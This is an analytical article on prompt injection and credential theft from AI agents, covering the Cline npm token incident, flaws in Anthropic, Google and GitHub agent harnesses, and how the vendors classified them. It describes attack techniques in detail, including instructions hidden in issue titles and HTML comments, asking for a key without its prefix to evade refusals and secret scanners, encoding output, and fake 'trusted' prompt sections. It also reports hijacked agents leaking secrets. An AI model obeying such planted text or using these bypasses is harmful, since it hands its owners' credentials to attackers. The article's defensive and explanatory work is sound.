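# Prompt injection and credential exposure in AI agent tools: fixable vulnerability or inherent limitation?

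## What is credential exposure by prompt injection?

Credential exposure by prompt injection is a way of stealing passwords and other secrets from AI agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, read files or call web services. For that work it needs credentials, such as passwords, API keys and access tokens, which prove its authority to a computer system. Agents also read web pages, emails and messages from people who have no authority to instruct them. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. A credential is exposed if such text leads an agent to disclose it to someone with no right to it.

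Attackers used this method in February 2026 against Cline, a project that makes an AI coding assistant, according to The Hacker News (2026). They put instructions in the title of a message to the project, and an agent that sorted incoming messages read the title. The attackers obtained a token for publishing on npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, and used it to release an unauthorised version of Cline.

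Vendors and researchers disagree about what sort of problem this is. Some treat it as a bug and patch it. Others see it as a drawback that comes with a useful feature, or as a result of how developers put agents together. Still others doubt that any design can remove it.

### An agent that sorts GitHub issues

GitHub is a website where programmers store and discuss code. On a public project, almost anyone can open an issue, a message that reports a fault or requests a feature, and someone then has to sort these messages by type. GitHub Next's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) includes the complete text of an agent that does this sorting, from a team within GitHub that builds and runs such agents. A few lines of settings start the agent when someone opens or reopens an issue and stop it after five minutes. Below them, short instructions in plain English direct the model to find unlabeled issues,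 research each one in the code, add one of seven labels (such as `bug`, `question` or `good-first-issue`) and leave the author a comment explaining the choice.

The model only produces text, some of which is a request to use a tool, such as to fetch an issue or add a label. The harness, which is the software around the model, builds the prompt, runs the tools and enforces permissions. It passes each result back to the model and repeats the cycle until the job is done. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines the harness as the loop that calls the model and handles its tool calls. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and model together. A weakness can therefore be in either part, and a vendor can usually rewrite a harness much faster than it can retrain a model.

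The sorting agent needs two credentials. The first is an API key or equivalent token for the model, which normally runs on its vendor's servers. The second is a GitHub token, which a program needs to label issues or comment on them. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes a ready-made harness for running the Claude model on GitHub. Its setup instructions tell the project's owner to save the first credential as a repository secret and install an app that can read and write the project's code, issues and pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The standard app comes with thirteen permissions because several Claude products share it and GitHub does not let an owner accept only some of them. An owner who wants to grant less can build a custom app with only the permissions for code, issues and pull requests.

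The harness typically runs on a continuous integration (CI) runner, a machine that automatically builds, tests or reviews code when something happens in a repository. Depending on the project, that machine may also hold cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys to outside services (Microsoft, 2026). An agent that only sorts issues needs none of these. GitHub Security Lab found a project in which a user's issue could start the sorting agent while the agent had access to the API key, and warned that the flaw might let an attacker extract secrets.

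Most such secrets are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who has a copy, from any machine. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a paper proposing a replacement for them, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Of those servers, 88% required credentials and 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a scheme for issuing tokens that grant limited access.

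### One stream of text

The harness gives the model the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the issue as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Developers mark the boundaries between these parts. OpenAI, for example, documents a format in which special tokens show where each message begins and ends and which role it belongs to. But the markers are also tokens in the same sequence, and a model learns in training how much weight to give them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that "there is only ever 'next token'".

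Experimental evidence suggests that role markers are weak. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measured how models internally represent who is speaking, and found that when the role marker and the style of the text conflicted, the representation followed the style. A model can therefore represent a web page passage that imitates a user's request as a real user request, and give it the same authority.

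Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its paper *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Ten days later a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether something like SQL injection, an older attack on databases, would work on services built on GPT-3, and called it a "prompt-injection attack". That September, Willison (2022) proposed the same name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and popularised it, later crediting the tweet.

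Willison's example came from Riley Goodside, who had asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence from English into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the directions above and translate it as "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 answered "Haha pwned!!". Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain directions meant to trick it, but GPT-3 gave the same answer.

This is direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in material that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a GitHub issue, and the victim is someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. They found that instructions on a web page could steer the chat assistant in the browser's sidebar even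 when the user could not see them. They argued that processing retrieved text had become comparable to running a stranger's code, and they named credentials among the data that an attacker might extract.

Attackers can hide instructions in the same place in a GitHub issue. Microsoft found an issue with instructions inside an HTML comment, which a browser does not display but a model receives with the rest of the raw text. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that the stakes are higher than they were for the translation service. A hijacked agent runs commands, while a hijacked chatbot produces bad text that its user can read and reject.

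### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for part of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. Users could tell the compiler which file to write debugging output to. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there, and the billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

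A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's explanation was that the compiler "serves two masters" and could not indicate whose authority it meant to use for a given file. He did not blame its code, which had been correct when written and "became wrong" only when the company added the extra permission. Checking for forbidden file names would not have helped much, since other files were also sensitive and some requests to write in that directory were legitimate.

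Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, objects that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. The user would supply a capability for the debugging file, the company would supply another for the statistics, and no user could gain access to the bills just by naming the file.

The issue-sorting agent is in the same position as the compiler, because it acts with the maintainers' authority on text from strangers who have none. It is also easier to confuse, because it accepts prose, while the compiler accepted only a file name from its users.

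### Theft, misuse and accident

In the confused deputy case at Tymshare, the user got the compiler to use its permission without ever obtaining that permission. The equivalent for an agent is credential misuse, in which the attacker makes the agent use its credential for the attacker's purpose without learning what the credential is. Microsoft describes a case involving a copy of a large documentation project. An issue disguised as a feature request led a bot, step by step, to add hidden code to a page and open a pull request. The attacker did not see any token. But if someone had merged the change, the page would have sent its visitors' session tokens to the attacker, so misusing one credential would have exposed many others.

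Credential theft and misuse call for different defences. An exposed credential works from the attacker's machine until someone revokes it, and keeping it out of the agent's reach prevents the theft. That precaution does much less against misuse. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of a company that makes a credential vault for agents, concedes that an agent holding no secret can still carry out a destructive operation if it has permission to.

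Many credentials leak with no attacker involved, as when a user pastes a key into a chat or a developer leaves one in published code. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents, and found 520 with credential leaks. Developer negligence caused the leaks in 437 of these skills, and the other 83 were malicious. The most common mistake was printing a credential while debugging, which accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 flaws in the negligent group. Printing a key to one's own screen used to be fairly harmless, but many harnesses now feed printed output back to the model, where a later question or an injected instruction can retrieve it. The number of leaked credentials is therefore a poor measure of how many leaks began with prompt injection.

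### Bug, trade-off, architecture or limit

Four classifications recur in arguments about these thefts. They differ in what a repair would involve.

A bug is unintended behaviour that a code change can fix without removing a function. In April 2026, Microsoft found one in Anthropic's GitHub harness, which was meant to hide its API key from the sorting agent's tools. The tool for running commands worked in a cleaned environment, but the tool for reading files did not, so it could read the key. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files within a week. Users lost no function, because sorting issues never required reading those files.

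A design trade-off is an exposure that the developer knowingly accepts for function, convenience or cost, and could remove by giving some of that up. By default, only users with write access to the project can start Anthropic's harness, but a setting lets others start it too. GitHub Next similarly calls issue sorting one of the "rare cases" in which a maintainer might switch off lockdown mode so that the agent sees issues from people outside the project. Leaving the restriction on removes the exposure, but strangers' issues then go unsorted. Some trade-offs are easier to reverse. An owner who stores a long-lived API key can instead have the harness obtain new access for each run, though this takes more work to set up.

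An exposure is an architectural property if it follows from how the parts of a system are arranged. If one process reads strangers' issues, holds a token that can change the project and has a way to send data out, the token is at risk even if every component works as its developers intended. The exposure lasts until someone rearranges the parts, as Hardy proposed for the compiler. In Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) released as a public preview in June, the agent runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach, and has read-only permissions by default. The agent proposes a label, and a separate stage checks the proposal before applying it, so the job that runs the model doesn't need write permission. A credential proxy, a separate program that adds a key to approved requests, can similarly keep the model's API key away from the agent.

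An inherent limitation is an exposure that no change can remove while the agent still does its job. The owner can only make an attack less likely or less damaging, or decide not to use an agent for the job. The sorting agent has at least one minor inherent limitation. Its task is to judge issues by what their authors write, so a stranger who invents a convincing fault can get an issue labeled `bug`. Whether credential theft is also an inherent limitation is disputed.

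People often confuse architectural exposures with inherent ones. Developers can remove an architectural exposure by changing the design, even if the change is expensive and nobody has made it yet, whereas removing an inherent one means giving up the function. Showing that an exposure is architectural requires identifying the arrangement that causes it, but showing that it is inherent requires ruling out every alternative. A single working design that does the same job without the exposure refutes the claim that it is inherent.

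Much then depends on what counts as the agent's function. Letting it read strangers' issues is a trade-off if its job is to sort issues from the project's own team. If its job is to sort everything the public sends in, it has to read strangers' text, and no setting can change that. One attack can also combine several kinds of exposure. Microsoft demonstrated the file-reading flaw, which is a bug, on a workflow that was open to users without write access, which is a trade-off.

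Liu and colleagues call the root cause in coding assistants "architectural, not behavioral" because nothing in the token stream separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, and they urge vendors to build clearer boundaries. David C goes further and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike the classical kind, which developers can fix. Even if models are inherently confusable, credential exposure is inherent only if every useful agent has to leave a credential where a confused model can disclose it. David C also recommends safeguards outside the model that restrict what it can do once confused.

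## How does hostile text lead an agent to give up a key?

For hostile text to lead to a theft, it must confuse the model, someone must already have put a credential within the agent's reach, and the stolen copy must work somewhere else. Kenney and colleagues divide this sequence into five stages, each of which depends on a different condition.

| Stage | What happens | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
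| Introduction | A reusable secret enters the agent's system in a message, a source file, a tool definition or an MCP configuration file | Someone supplies the key itself |
| Propagation | The system copies the secret into the model's context, the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code or error messages | The software keeps what it processes and does not strip out secrets |
| Trigger | Injected text, a malicious tool response or a plain model error leads the agent to disclose the secret or misuse it | The agent reads the text and the model complies, or the model makes a mistake |
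| Execution | The credential authorises someone to read, change, delete, publish or spend | The credential carries enough permission to do harm |
| Persistence | The thief uses the credential from another machine, outside the original session | The credential works for any holder and is still valid |

Prompt injection appears only at the trigger stage, and other events can also trigger a leak. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a case with no attacker, in which a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all the environment variables on the computer and leaked live passwords.

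The scheme fits a key pasted into a chat better than a key on a CI runner. A pasted key is already in the model's context and the saved conversation when the attacker's text arrives. A key on a runner is usually somewhere the model has not looked, so the injected text has to make the agent fetch it, and the copying comes after the trigger. Kenney and colleagues also include no separate stage for the key leaving the agent's environment. A thief who wants to use the key elsewhere needs an exit channel, which is any route for data out of that environment.

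Blocking any one of these steps can stop the theft of a key. A credential proxy does this by keeping the key from the agent, but hostile text can still lead the agent to misuse the key through the proxy.

### Where the credentials sit

Developers often give a program a key through an environment variable, a named value that the operating system keeps for each running program. Skverer's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (2025), a study by the security company Astrix, found that MCP servers receive 79% of their API keys this way. When one program starts another, the new program normally inherits a copy of these variables. Any command an agent runs therefore gets the agent's keys unless the harness removes them.

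Other credentials are stored in files. An agent on a developer's laptop can typically read whatever the developer can, which according to *Agent Authenticator* may include a key for logging in to remote machines, a cloud profile and an npm token. Chen and colleagues call this "ambient authority". An installed skill receives all the privileges of the program that runs it, and nobody approves its access to each credential. For *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, analysed data from 6,943 machines compromised by Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading worm that steals developers' tokens. It found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, or about nine copies of each. CI runners made up 59% of the machines.

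MCP configuration files are one case of the same problem. Many outside services do not support OAuth, so the user has to give the MCP server a long-lived API key. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that the application running the agent often keeps that key in a configuration file and passes it to the server when the server starts. The security firm saw this pattern in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab. According to GitGuardian, popular setup guides often recommend putting keys directly into such files.

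Instead of storing a key, an owner can attach a role to a cloud machine or sandbox, and programs inside it then obtain temporary credentials for that role. Temporary credentials give a thief less time, but malicious code running in the sandbox can obtain them too. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) describes a flaw that Sergio Garcia of BeyondTrust found in Amazon's toolkit for building agents. A specially written package name, passed to a function that installs Python packages, ran commands inside the sandbox. If the customer had attached a role, those commands could collect its credentials. The flaw was an ordinary error in how the toolkit assembled a command, and exploiting it did not require deceiving a model, but an agent that takes package names from a stranger's text could have delivered the malicious name.

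A logged-in browser holds session cookies, which websites accept in place of a password. An agent that operates the browser can act inside those sessions without knowing the cookies. LayerX, a browser security company, tested six such agents against a hostile page, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The user opened a page containing a puzzle and asked the agent to solve it. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, which led the agent to treat the usual rules as suspended. All six agents completed the last step, which was to open an address that redirected to the user's GitHub repository, copy the login details from a file there and enter them in the game.

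The agents misused the browsers' sessions to reach a file and leaked the secret in it, but the session cookies never left the browsers. LayerX had created the plain text file for the test. It reports no success rate, so the experiment shows that the attack can work on each product but not how reliably. LayerX notified five of the vendors in October 2025 and Anthropic in January 2026. When *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) covered the work in June 2026, OpenAI had fixed the problem, Perplexity had closed the report without acting, and Fellou, Genspark and Sigma had not replied. Anthropic had tried a patch, which LayerX says failed.

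### Ways out

An exit channel can be any output the attacker can read. For Anthropic's GitHub harness, Microsoft lists a web request to a server the attacker controls, an issue comment, and the run log if the owner has switched on full output. Pull requests and commits also work. In a 2025 case that *Agent Authenticator* summarises, hostile text in an issue led an agent to copy material from private repositories into a public pull request. The 2026 Comment and Control attack also got secrets out through GitHub itself.

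Blocking web requests to unknown servers closes only some of these routes. An agent that sorts issues, for example, still has to post public comments. The attacker can also plan ahead, because anyone can read the workflow settings in a public project's repository. These settings list the agent's tools and indicate which of its outputs an outsider will see.

Printed output is a less obvious way for a key to leak. Of the 520 leaking skills that Chen and colleagues found, 394 exposed credentials in text they printed, compared with 68 that sent them to an attacker's server. Printing alone does not take a key off the machine, but once the harness passes the output back to the model, the agent can repeat the key in a comment or a web request.

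### A gap in Anthropic's GitHub harness

The flaw that Microsoft found in April 2026 involved most of these elements. The harness receives the owner's Anthropic API key in its process environment. Anthropic had anticipated that a stranger's issue might hijack the model. When an owner lets people without write access start the workflow, the harness automatically removes secrets from the environment of any command the model runs. It can also run those commands in a Linux sandbox. A hijacked agent that ran a command to list its environment variables would not find the key.

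The file-reading tool ran inside the harness's own process, where the key still was, rather than starting a separate program that the harness could clean or confine. Linux presents the environment of a running process as a file, and the tool could open that file like any other.

Two more defences were meant to stop the agent from publishing the key once it had read it. The first was the model's training, which Microsoft expected would make Claude refuse to print a string that was plainly an Anthropic key. The second was GitHub's secret scanner, which looks for known credential formats in issues, pull requests and logs and hides any it finds.

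Anthropic's keys all begin with the same few characters, which made them easy to recognise. Microsoft's researchers wrote an issue that described the task as a compliance review and asked for the key without those characters. The requested output no longer looked like a credential, and the model complied. The scanner found no match for its pattern. An attacker could then add the missing characters to recover the whole key. Both defences relied on the opening characters to recognise a key, although they looked independent.

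Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026 through HackerOne, a service that passes vulnerability reports to companies. On 5 May Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.128, whose file-reading tool blocks access to some sensitive system files regardless of the model's output.

Microsoft built the workflow used in this test. Its researchers first had a frontier AI model probe the harness from outside for an hour, but it found nothing useful. They found the flaw only after giving the model the harness's code and directing its work. Microsoft does not report that anyone used the flaw against a real project. An attacker who did could have run Anthropic's models at the key owner's expense until the owner cancelled the key, and might have found other credentials in the same environment.

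### How common the conditions are

The figures for 5,205 MCP servers that *Agent Authenticator* cites come originally from Skverer's study. The researchers collected 5,205 GitHub repositories, downloaded the README file from each, and had a language model classify the README's statements about credentials. They did not examine running servers. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages seem to be based on fewer than 4,000 repositories.

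The best-known figure, that 88% of servers need credentials, is also the least reliable. It appears to include the 26.4% for which the model could not identify a credential type, and Skverer warns that the yes-or-no judgement behind it is probably inaccurate. The finding that about 53% use static keys or personal access tokens is more informative. It suggests that those servers meet the conditions for introduction and persistence, though it does not establish that an outsider could reach any of the keys.

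GitGuardian detected 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025. The company reports a 34% increase over 2024, but that depends on which 2024 count one uses. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) charts 21 million for that year, while Kenney and colleagues quote 23.8 million from the company's earlier figures, which would make the increase about 20%. Kenney and colleagues also point out that such totals vary with the detector's coverage and its rules for removing duplicates, and that a match does not prove a key ever worked.

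GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 were valid. More than 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. People published most of these keys in their own code, without any attack on an agent, so the figures are evidence of how many reusable secrets are available and how long a thief can expect one to work.

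The skills study by Chen and colleagues comes closer to measuring whether hostile text triggers the leak. The researchers selected 3,156 suspicious skills from a sample of 17,022 and ran them in a sandbox with fake credentials, using Claude Code as the agent. Each skill ran three times normally, then three times with hostile instructions planted in material it had to read, such as a web page. In 237 skills, credentials leaked at least once under attack but no more than once in the three normal runs. Those skills make up 1.4% of the full sample and nearly half of the 520 skills with leaks of any kind.

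A skill counted among the 237 if it leaked in at least one of three attempts, so a persistent attacker could exploit these skills, but any single attempt might well fail. The paper also states that 466 of the 520 skills leak credentials during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with the 237 that seldom or never did so without an attack. Its evidence that credentials remain exposed after removal is clearer. After the owners of 107 repositories removed credentials from their code, the same credentials were still in more than 50 independent copies.

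### Attacks outside the laboratory

Microsoft began its research because it had seen injection attempts in public repositories, aimed at workflows that used several vendors' agents. In the copied documentation project, the hostile text took control of the bot, but Microsoft reports no stolen credential. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to find out which payloads worked before exploiting or disclosing them.

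Another incomplete attack came to light in October 2026. In *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, Marc David (2026) describes a file that the company Forever Security found planted in a customer's Downloads folder. It had a filename that coding agents recognise as project instructions, and it contained instructions to install a known malicious npm package. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but it could not determine how the file got there.

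The hackerbot-claw campaign stole tokens without needing to deceive an AI agent on the target's side. Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account of that name attacked at least seven projects, including some belonging to Microsoft and Datadog. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on a Claude model. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, describes token thefts from two of the projects, awesome-go (a popular directory of Go software) and Trivy (a widely used security scanner). In both, a workflow fetched code that a stranger had proposed and ran it with the project's own permissions. Nineteen minutes after Trivy's workflow ran, the attacker was using the stolen token to change the repository, and later made it private and deleted years of releases.

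The campaign did include an attempt at prompt injection, against a project called ambient-code. The attacker replaced a file that Claude Code loads as trusted project instructions with directions to alter the project and post a false approval. A second, subtler version presented similar directions as review guidelines. Claude identified both as attacks and refused. The workflow allowed it only a few commands for viewing and commenting, so it could not have changed any files even if it had complied. Pillar Security's *hackerbot-claw adversarial agent targets top GitHub repos* describes another part of the campaign, in which a plain-language prompt directed developers' own AI assistants to do the harvesting. That is also prompt injection, but it does not explain the thefts that Sharma traces.

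News reports about AI tools and stolen credentials often concern malware. *Agent Authenticator* reports that in 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a package for software developers, took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines. The malware used AI tools it found on those machines to search for secrets, but it was already running before any model became involved. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* also covers planted code, designed to harvest credentials when someone opened it in an AI coding tool. Microsoft disabled more than 70 of its repositories in response.

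Cline is the case where prompt injection most probably led to a real theft, although the agent never had the stolen token. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains how this was possible. On 21 December 2025, the project introduced an agent to sort incoming issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent, which could run shell commands. The agent's workflow had few GitHub permissions and could not publish anything, but it shared a cache of reusable files with the workflow that released a new version of Cline every night. An attacker who could run code in the sorting workflow could flood the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then replace them with altered ones. The nightly workflow would load those files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens.

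Adnan Khan, a security researcher, discovered the weakness and reported it to Cline on 1 January 2026. Khan (2026) writes in *Clinejection* that an issue title got Claude to run the planted code in every test on a copy of the project. Cline did not respond until Khan published the details on 9 February. It then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on users' machines. That version was available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

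The nightly workflow failed in suspicious ways between 31 January and 3 February. Khan thought the sorting agent was the attacker's most obvious way in, but called the matter unclear. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, later recovered a deleted issue from an archive of GitHub activity. An unknown account had opened it on 28 January and closed it about five minutes later. Its title contained an instruction for the agent to install a package from the account's own copy of Cline, in wording taken from tests that Khan had left in a public repository.

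This means the agent was exposed to a working form of the attack a few days before the nightly workflow began to fail. Bargury could not recover the script that the package would have run, so the link between the issue and the altered cache is an inference, though a strong one. Hiding the sorting agent's own keys from it would not have protected the npm token. A separate cache for the release workflow would have closed this route to the token, and deleting the right token on 9 February would have left the thief unable to publish.

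## How did vendors classify the same attack?

Comment and Control is an attack in which text posted on GitHub makes an AI agent publish the credentials of the project it works for. Aonan Guan, a security engineer, disclosed it on 15 April 2026, after working on parts of it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. It succeeded against agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies confirmed the findings. However, they responded quite differently to much the same exposure.

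The name is a play on "command and control", the usual term for the channel through which an attacker directs hijacked machines and collects stolen data. The channel is normally a server the attacker runs, but here it is GitHub. The attacker puts instructions in an issue, a comment or a pull request title, and the stolen secrets appear in a comment, a log or a commit.

### The attack on each agent

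Claude Code Security Review is an Anthropic product that checks pull requests for security flaws and posts its findings as comments. It is separate from the general GitHub harness in which Microsoft found the file-reading flaw. Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026) traces the weakness to code that copied the pull request's title straight into the prompt, set no limit on the model's tools, and passed all its environment variables to the program that ran the model. Guan opened a pull request whose title contained instructions for Claude to run some commands. Claude ran them and posted the output, including the Anthropic API key and a GitHub token, as a "security finding" in a comment. The same output appeared in the run log, where few maintainers would look.

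Google's Gemini CLI Action answers issues and does routine coding work. Guan's group opened an issue with an instruction in its title, then added more forceful comments. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, the group got past Google's safety instructions by adding a fake section, labelled as trusted content, after the genuine text. Gemini then posted its own API key as a public comment.

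GitHub's Copilot agent was the hardest target. When a maintainer assigns it an issue, it writes code and opens a pull request. Guan wrote an issue that looked like a request for debugging help and hid the real instructions in an HTML comment. Unlike the other two attacks, this one needed a person to start the agent, but that person would have seen no sign of the hidden text.

GitHub had also added three protections that did not depend on the model's judgement, and each of them failed:

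- **Environment filtering** removed sensitive variables from the commands that Copilot ran. The harness's main process and an MCP server on the same machine still had them, and a command could inspect those processes.
- **Secret scanning** checked each commit for strings that begin like a GitHub token. The hidden instructions had Copilot encode its output first, so no string matched.
- **A network firewall** allowed connections only to approved sites. GitHub was one of them, because the agent has to deliver its code there.

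Copilot committed a file to its pull request, and Guan downloaded and decoded it. The file contained four credentials from the MCP server's process, including a personal access token. The filter and the scanner failed in much the same way as the ones Microsoft tested with Anthropic's general harness that month.

Guan describes demonstrations and names no victims. The Next Web refers to vulnerabilities "already being exploited in the wild" but identifies no project that lost credentials to any of these three attacks.

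### The replies

Guan reported the Claude attack to Anthropic in October 2025 and received a bounty in November. GitHub first closed the report, then paid in March 2026. The table combines the accounts from Guan, SecurityWeek and The Next Web.

| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Critical, 9.4 out of 10 | No published rating | At first, not "a significant security risk" |
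| Stated classification | Product "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | None reported | "Known issue", later an "architectural limitation" |
| Change made | Blocked one command and updated the documentation | Added warning text to the system prompt | None reported; said it was exploring further restrictions |
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Public notice | No CVE or advisory | No CVE or advisory | No CVE or advisory |

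The Next Web says Google's payment was undisclosed, but both Guan and SecurityWeek report the amount. The payments do not reliably show how serious each vendor thought the problem was, since Anthropic paid the least and is the only one known to have rated its flaw critical.

GitHub first closed the report as "Informative", a label for reports that need no action, and told Guan it could not reproduce the attack. Guan then reverse-engineered the published Copilot program and found the function that filters environment variables, along with its list of variables to remove. GitHub had evidently meant to keep those credentials from the agent's commands, but the commands had obtained them. That argument led GitHub to reopen the report and pay, though it still described the exposure as "a known consequence of the current runtime design".

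### Do the classifications fit?

By the definitions used here, Guan's evidence makes the Copilot leak a bug. GitHub intended the filter to keep credentials from the agent's commands, it failed, and nothing suggests that Copilot needs to read another process's secrets to write code. GitHub's own label is also accurate, because the bug had an architectural cause. The agent's commands ran on the same machine as programs holding the credentials, with enough access to inspect them, so filtering out more variables would not have helped. The fix is to separate the processes or take the credentials off the machine.

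GitHub told Guan it was looking for ways to restrict the access, so it did not regard the exposure as inherent. The word "limitation" in its reply is questionable because it suggests something permanent.

Anthropic replied, in effect, that the exposure is a design trade-off. Its documentation warns that the review product "should only be used to review trusted PRs" and recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer to approve workflows for all outside contributors. Repository owners who follow this advice remove most of the exposure to strangers but lose automatic review of strangers' code.

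That explains the decision to read strangers' text, but not the unrestricted tools. Guan argues that a reviewer should have only the tools that reviewing requires. If reviewing code does not require a general command line with the project's keys in its environment, Anthropic gained no function in exchange for the risk of providing one. Anthropic's fix also fits poorly with its explanation. Anthropic blocked the one command that Guan had used to list running processes, which suggests that it did want the keys to stay hidden. Guan points out that another ordinary command can read the same information. He told SecurityWeek that he had not tried a full bypass after the fix, but that the attack still worked in principle.

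Google treated an architectural exposure as a bug in the wording of the prompt. It added what Guan calls "guardrail prompts", which would make sense if the model had leaked its key because its instructions were unclear. However, Gemini already had safety instructions, and the attack overcame them with a few lines of text that claimed to be trusted. More instructions may make the next attempt harder, but the agent kept the same tools, so a successful injection could do as much as before.

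### Can a product be critical and working as designed?

Anthropic's 9.4 rating is compatible with the description "not designed to be hardened", because the rating measures severity, while the description concerns what Anthropic had undertaken to protect. The rating uses CVSS, the standard severity scale, on which scores of 9.0 and above are critical. A CVSS score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a weakness with how much damage follows, regardless of whether the developer intended the behaviour. The Next Web's account of how the score rose is consistent with this. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also take more sensitive data, such as GitHub tokens, confirmed that it could, and raised the rating from 9.3 to 9.4.

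If a product is critically dangerous when it processes a stranger's pull request and will remain so, the vendor has to tell owners before they connect it to a public project. Anthropic updated its security documentation after Guan's report, but owners who had already installed the product would have had no particular reason to read it again. Anthropic may have accepted this trade-off knowingly, but many project owners probably did not know about it. The lack of a CVE also made it harder for them to find out, since security scanners rely on CVEs to flag affected versions.

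Anthropic accepted responsibility for some prompt injection attacks. In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of reports called The Month of AI Bugs, mostly about coding agents. One described how injected text could make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read a file of secrets and send its contents out through network lookups without asking the user. Anthropic patched the flaw and issued a CVE. Microsoft did the same for an attack in which GitHub Copilot could edit its own settings to stop asking for the user's approval. Other vendors in the series left reported flaws unpatched for months.

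In both of the patched cases, the injection got past an approval step that the vendor had promised its users. Claude Code was supposed to ask before doing anything risky, but an overly broad list of safe commands let it proceed without asking. The security review product came with no such promise. On this reading, vendors accept an injection report as a bug when the attack crosses a boundary they advertised, and otherwise describe it as expected behaviour. The rule is coherent, but it has the awkward consequence that a vendor that promises less has fewer recognised bugs. It also fails to explain GitHub's first reply, because Copilot's filter was an advertised boundary.

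### Is the injection a bug at all?

Guan agrees with the vendors on one point, writing that the injection "is not a bug; it is context that the agent is designed to process". An agent has to read pull request titles to review pull requests, and it has to read issues to answer them. The attacker doesn't break a parser or send malformed data. Guan compares the attack to phishing, which works because employees have to open outside messages to do their jobs. Decades of spam filters and staff training have reduced phishing but not ended it, and he expects the same for prompt injection.

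From this he concludes that the deeper problem is architectural, because the agents hold powerful tools and secrets in the same environment that processes strangers' text. At one point he goes further and says that an agent needs both production secrets and untrusted input to do its job, so the two requirements are "in direct conflict". If that were true of every useful agent, the exposure would be inherent.

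His own advice weakens that stronger claim. He recommends giving each agent only the tools, secrets and network access its task requires, and observes that nobody would give a human intern production credentials for sorting issues. An agent that summarises issues, he writes, does not need a token that can change the project. In such cases, the owner can remove the conflict by taking the secret away. All three agents do have to read strangers' text, but that does not mean they need access to secrets while they read it. The phishing comparison also supports this, since one of the defences Guan lists is multi-factor authentication, which can make a stolen password useless even when the employee has been fooled.

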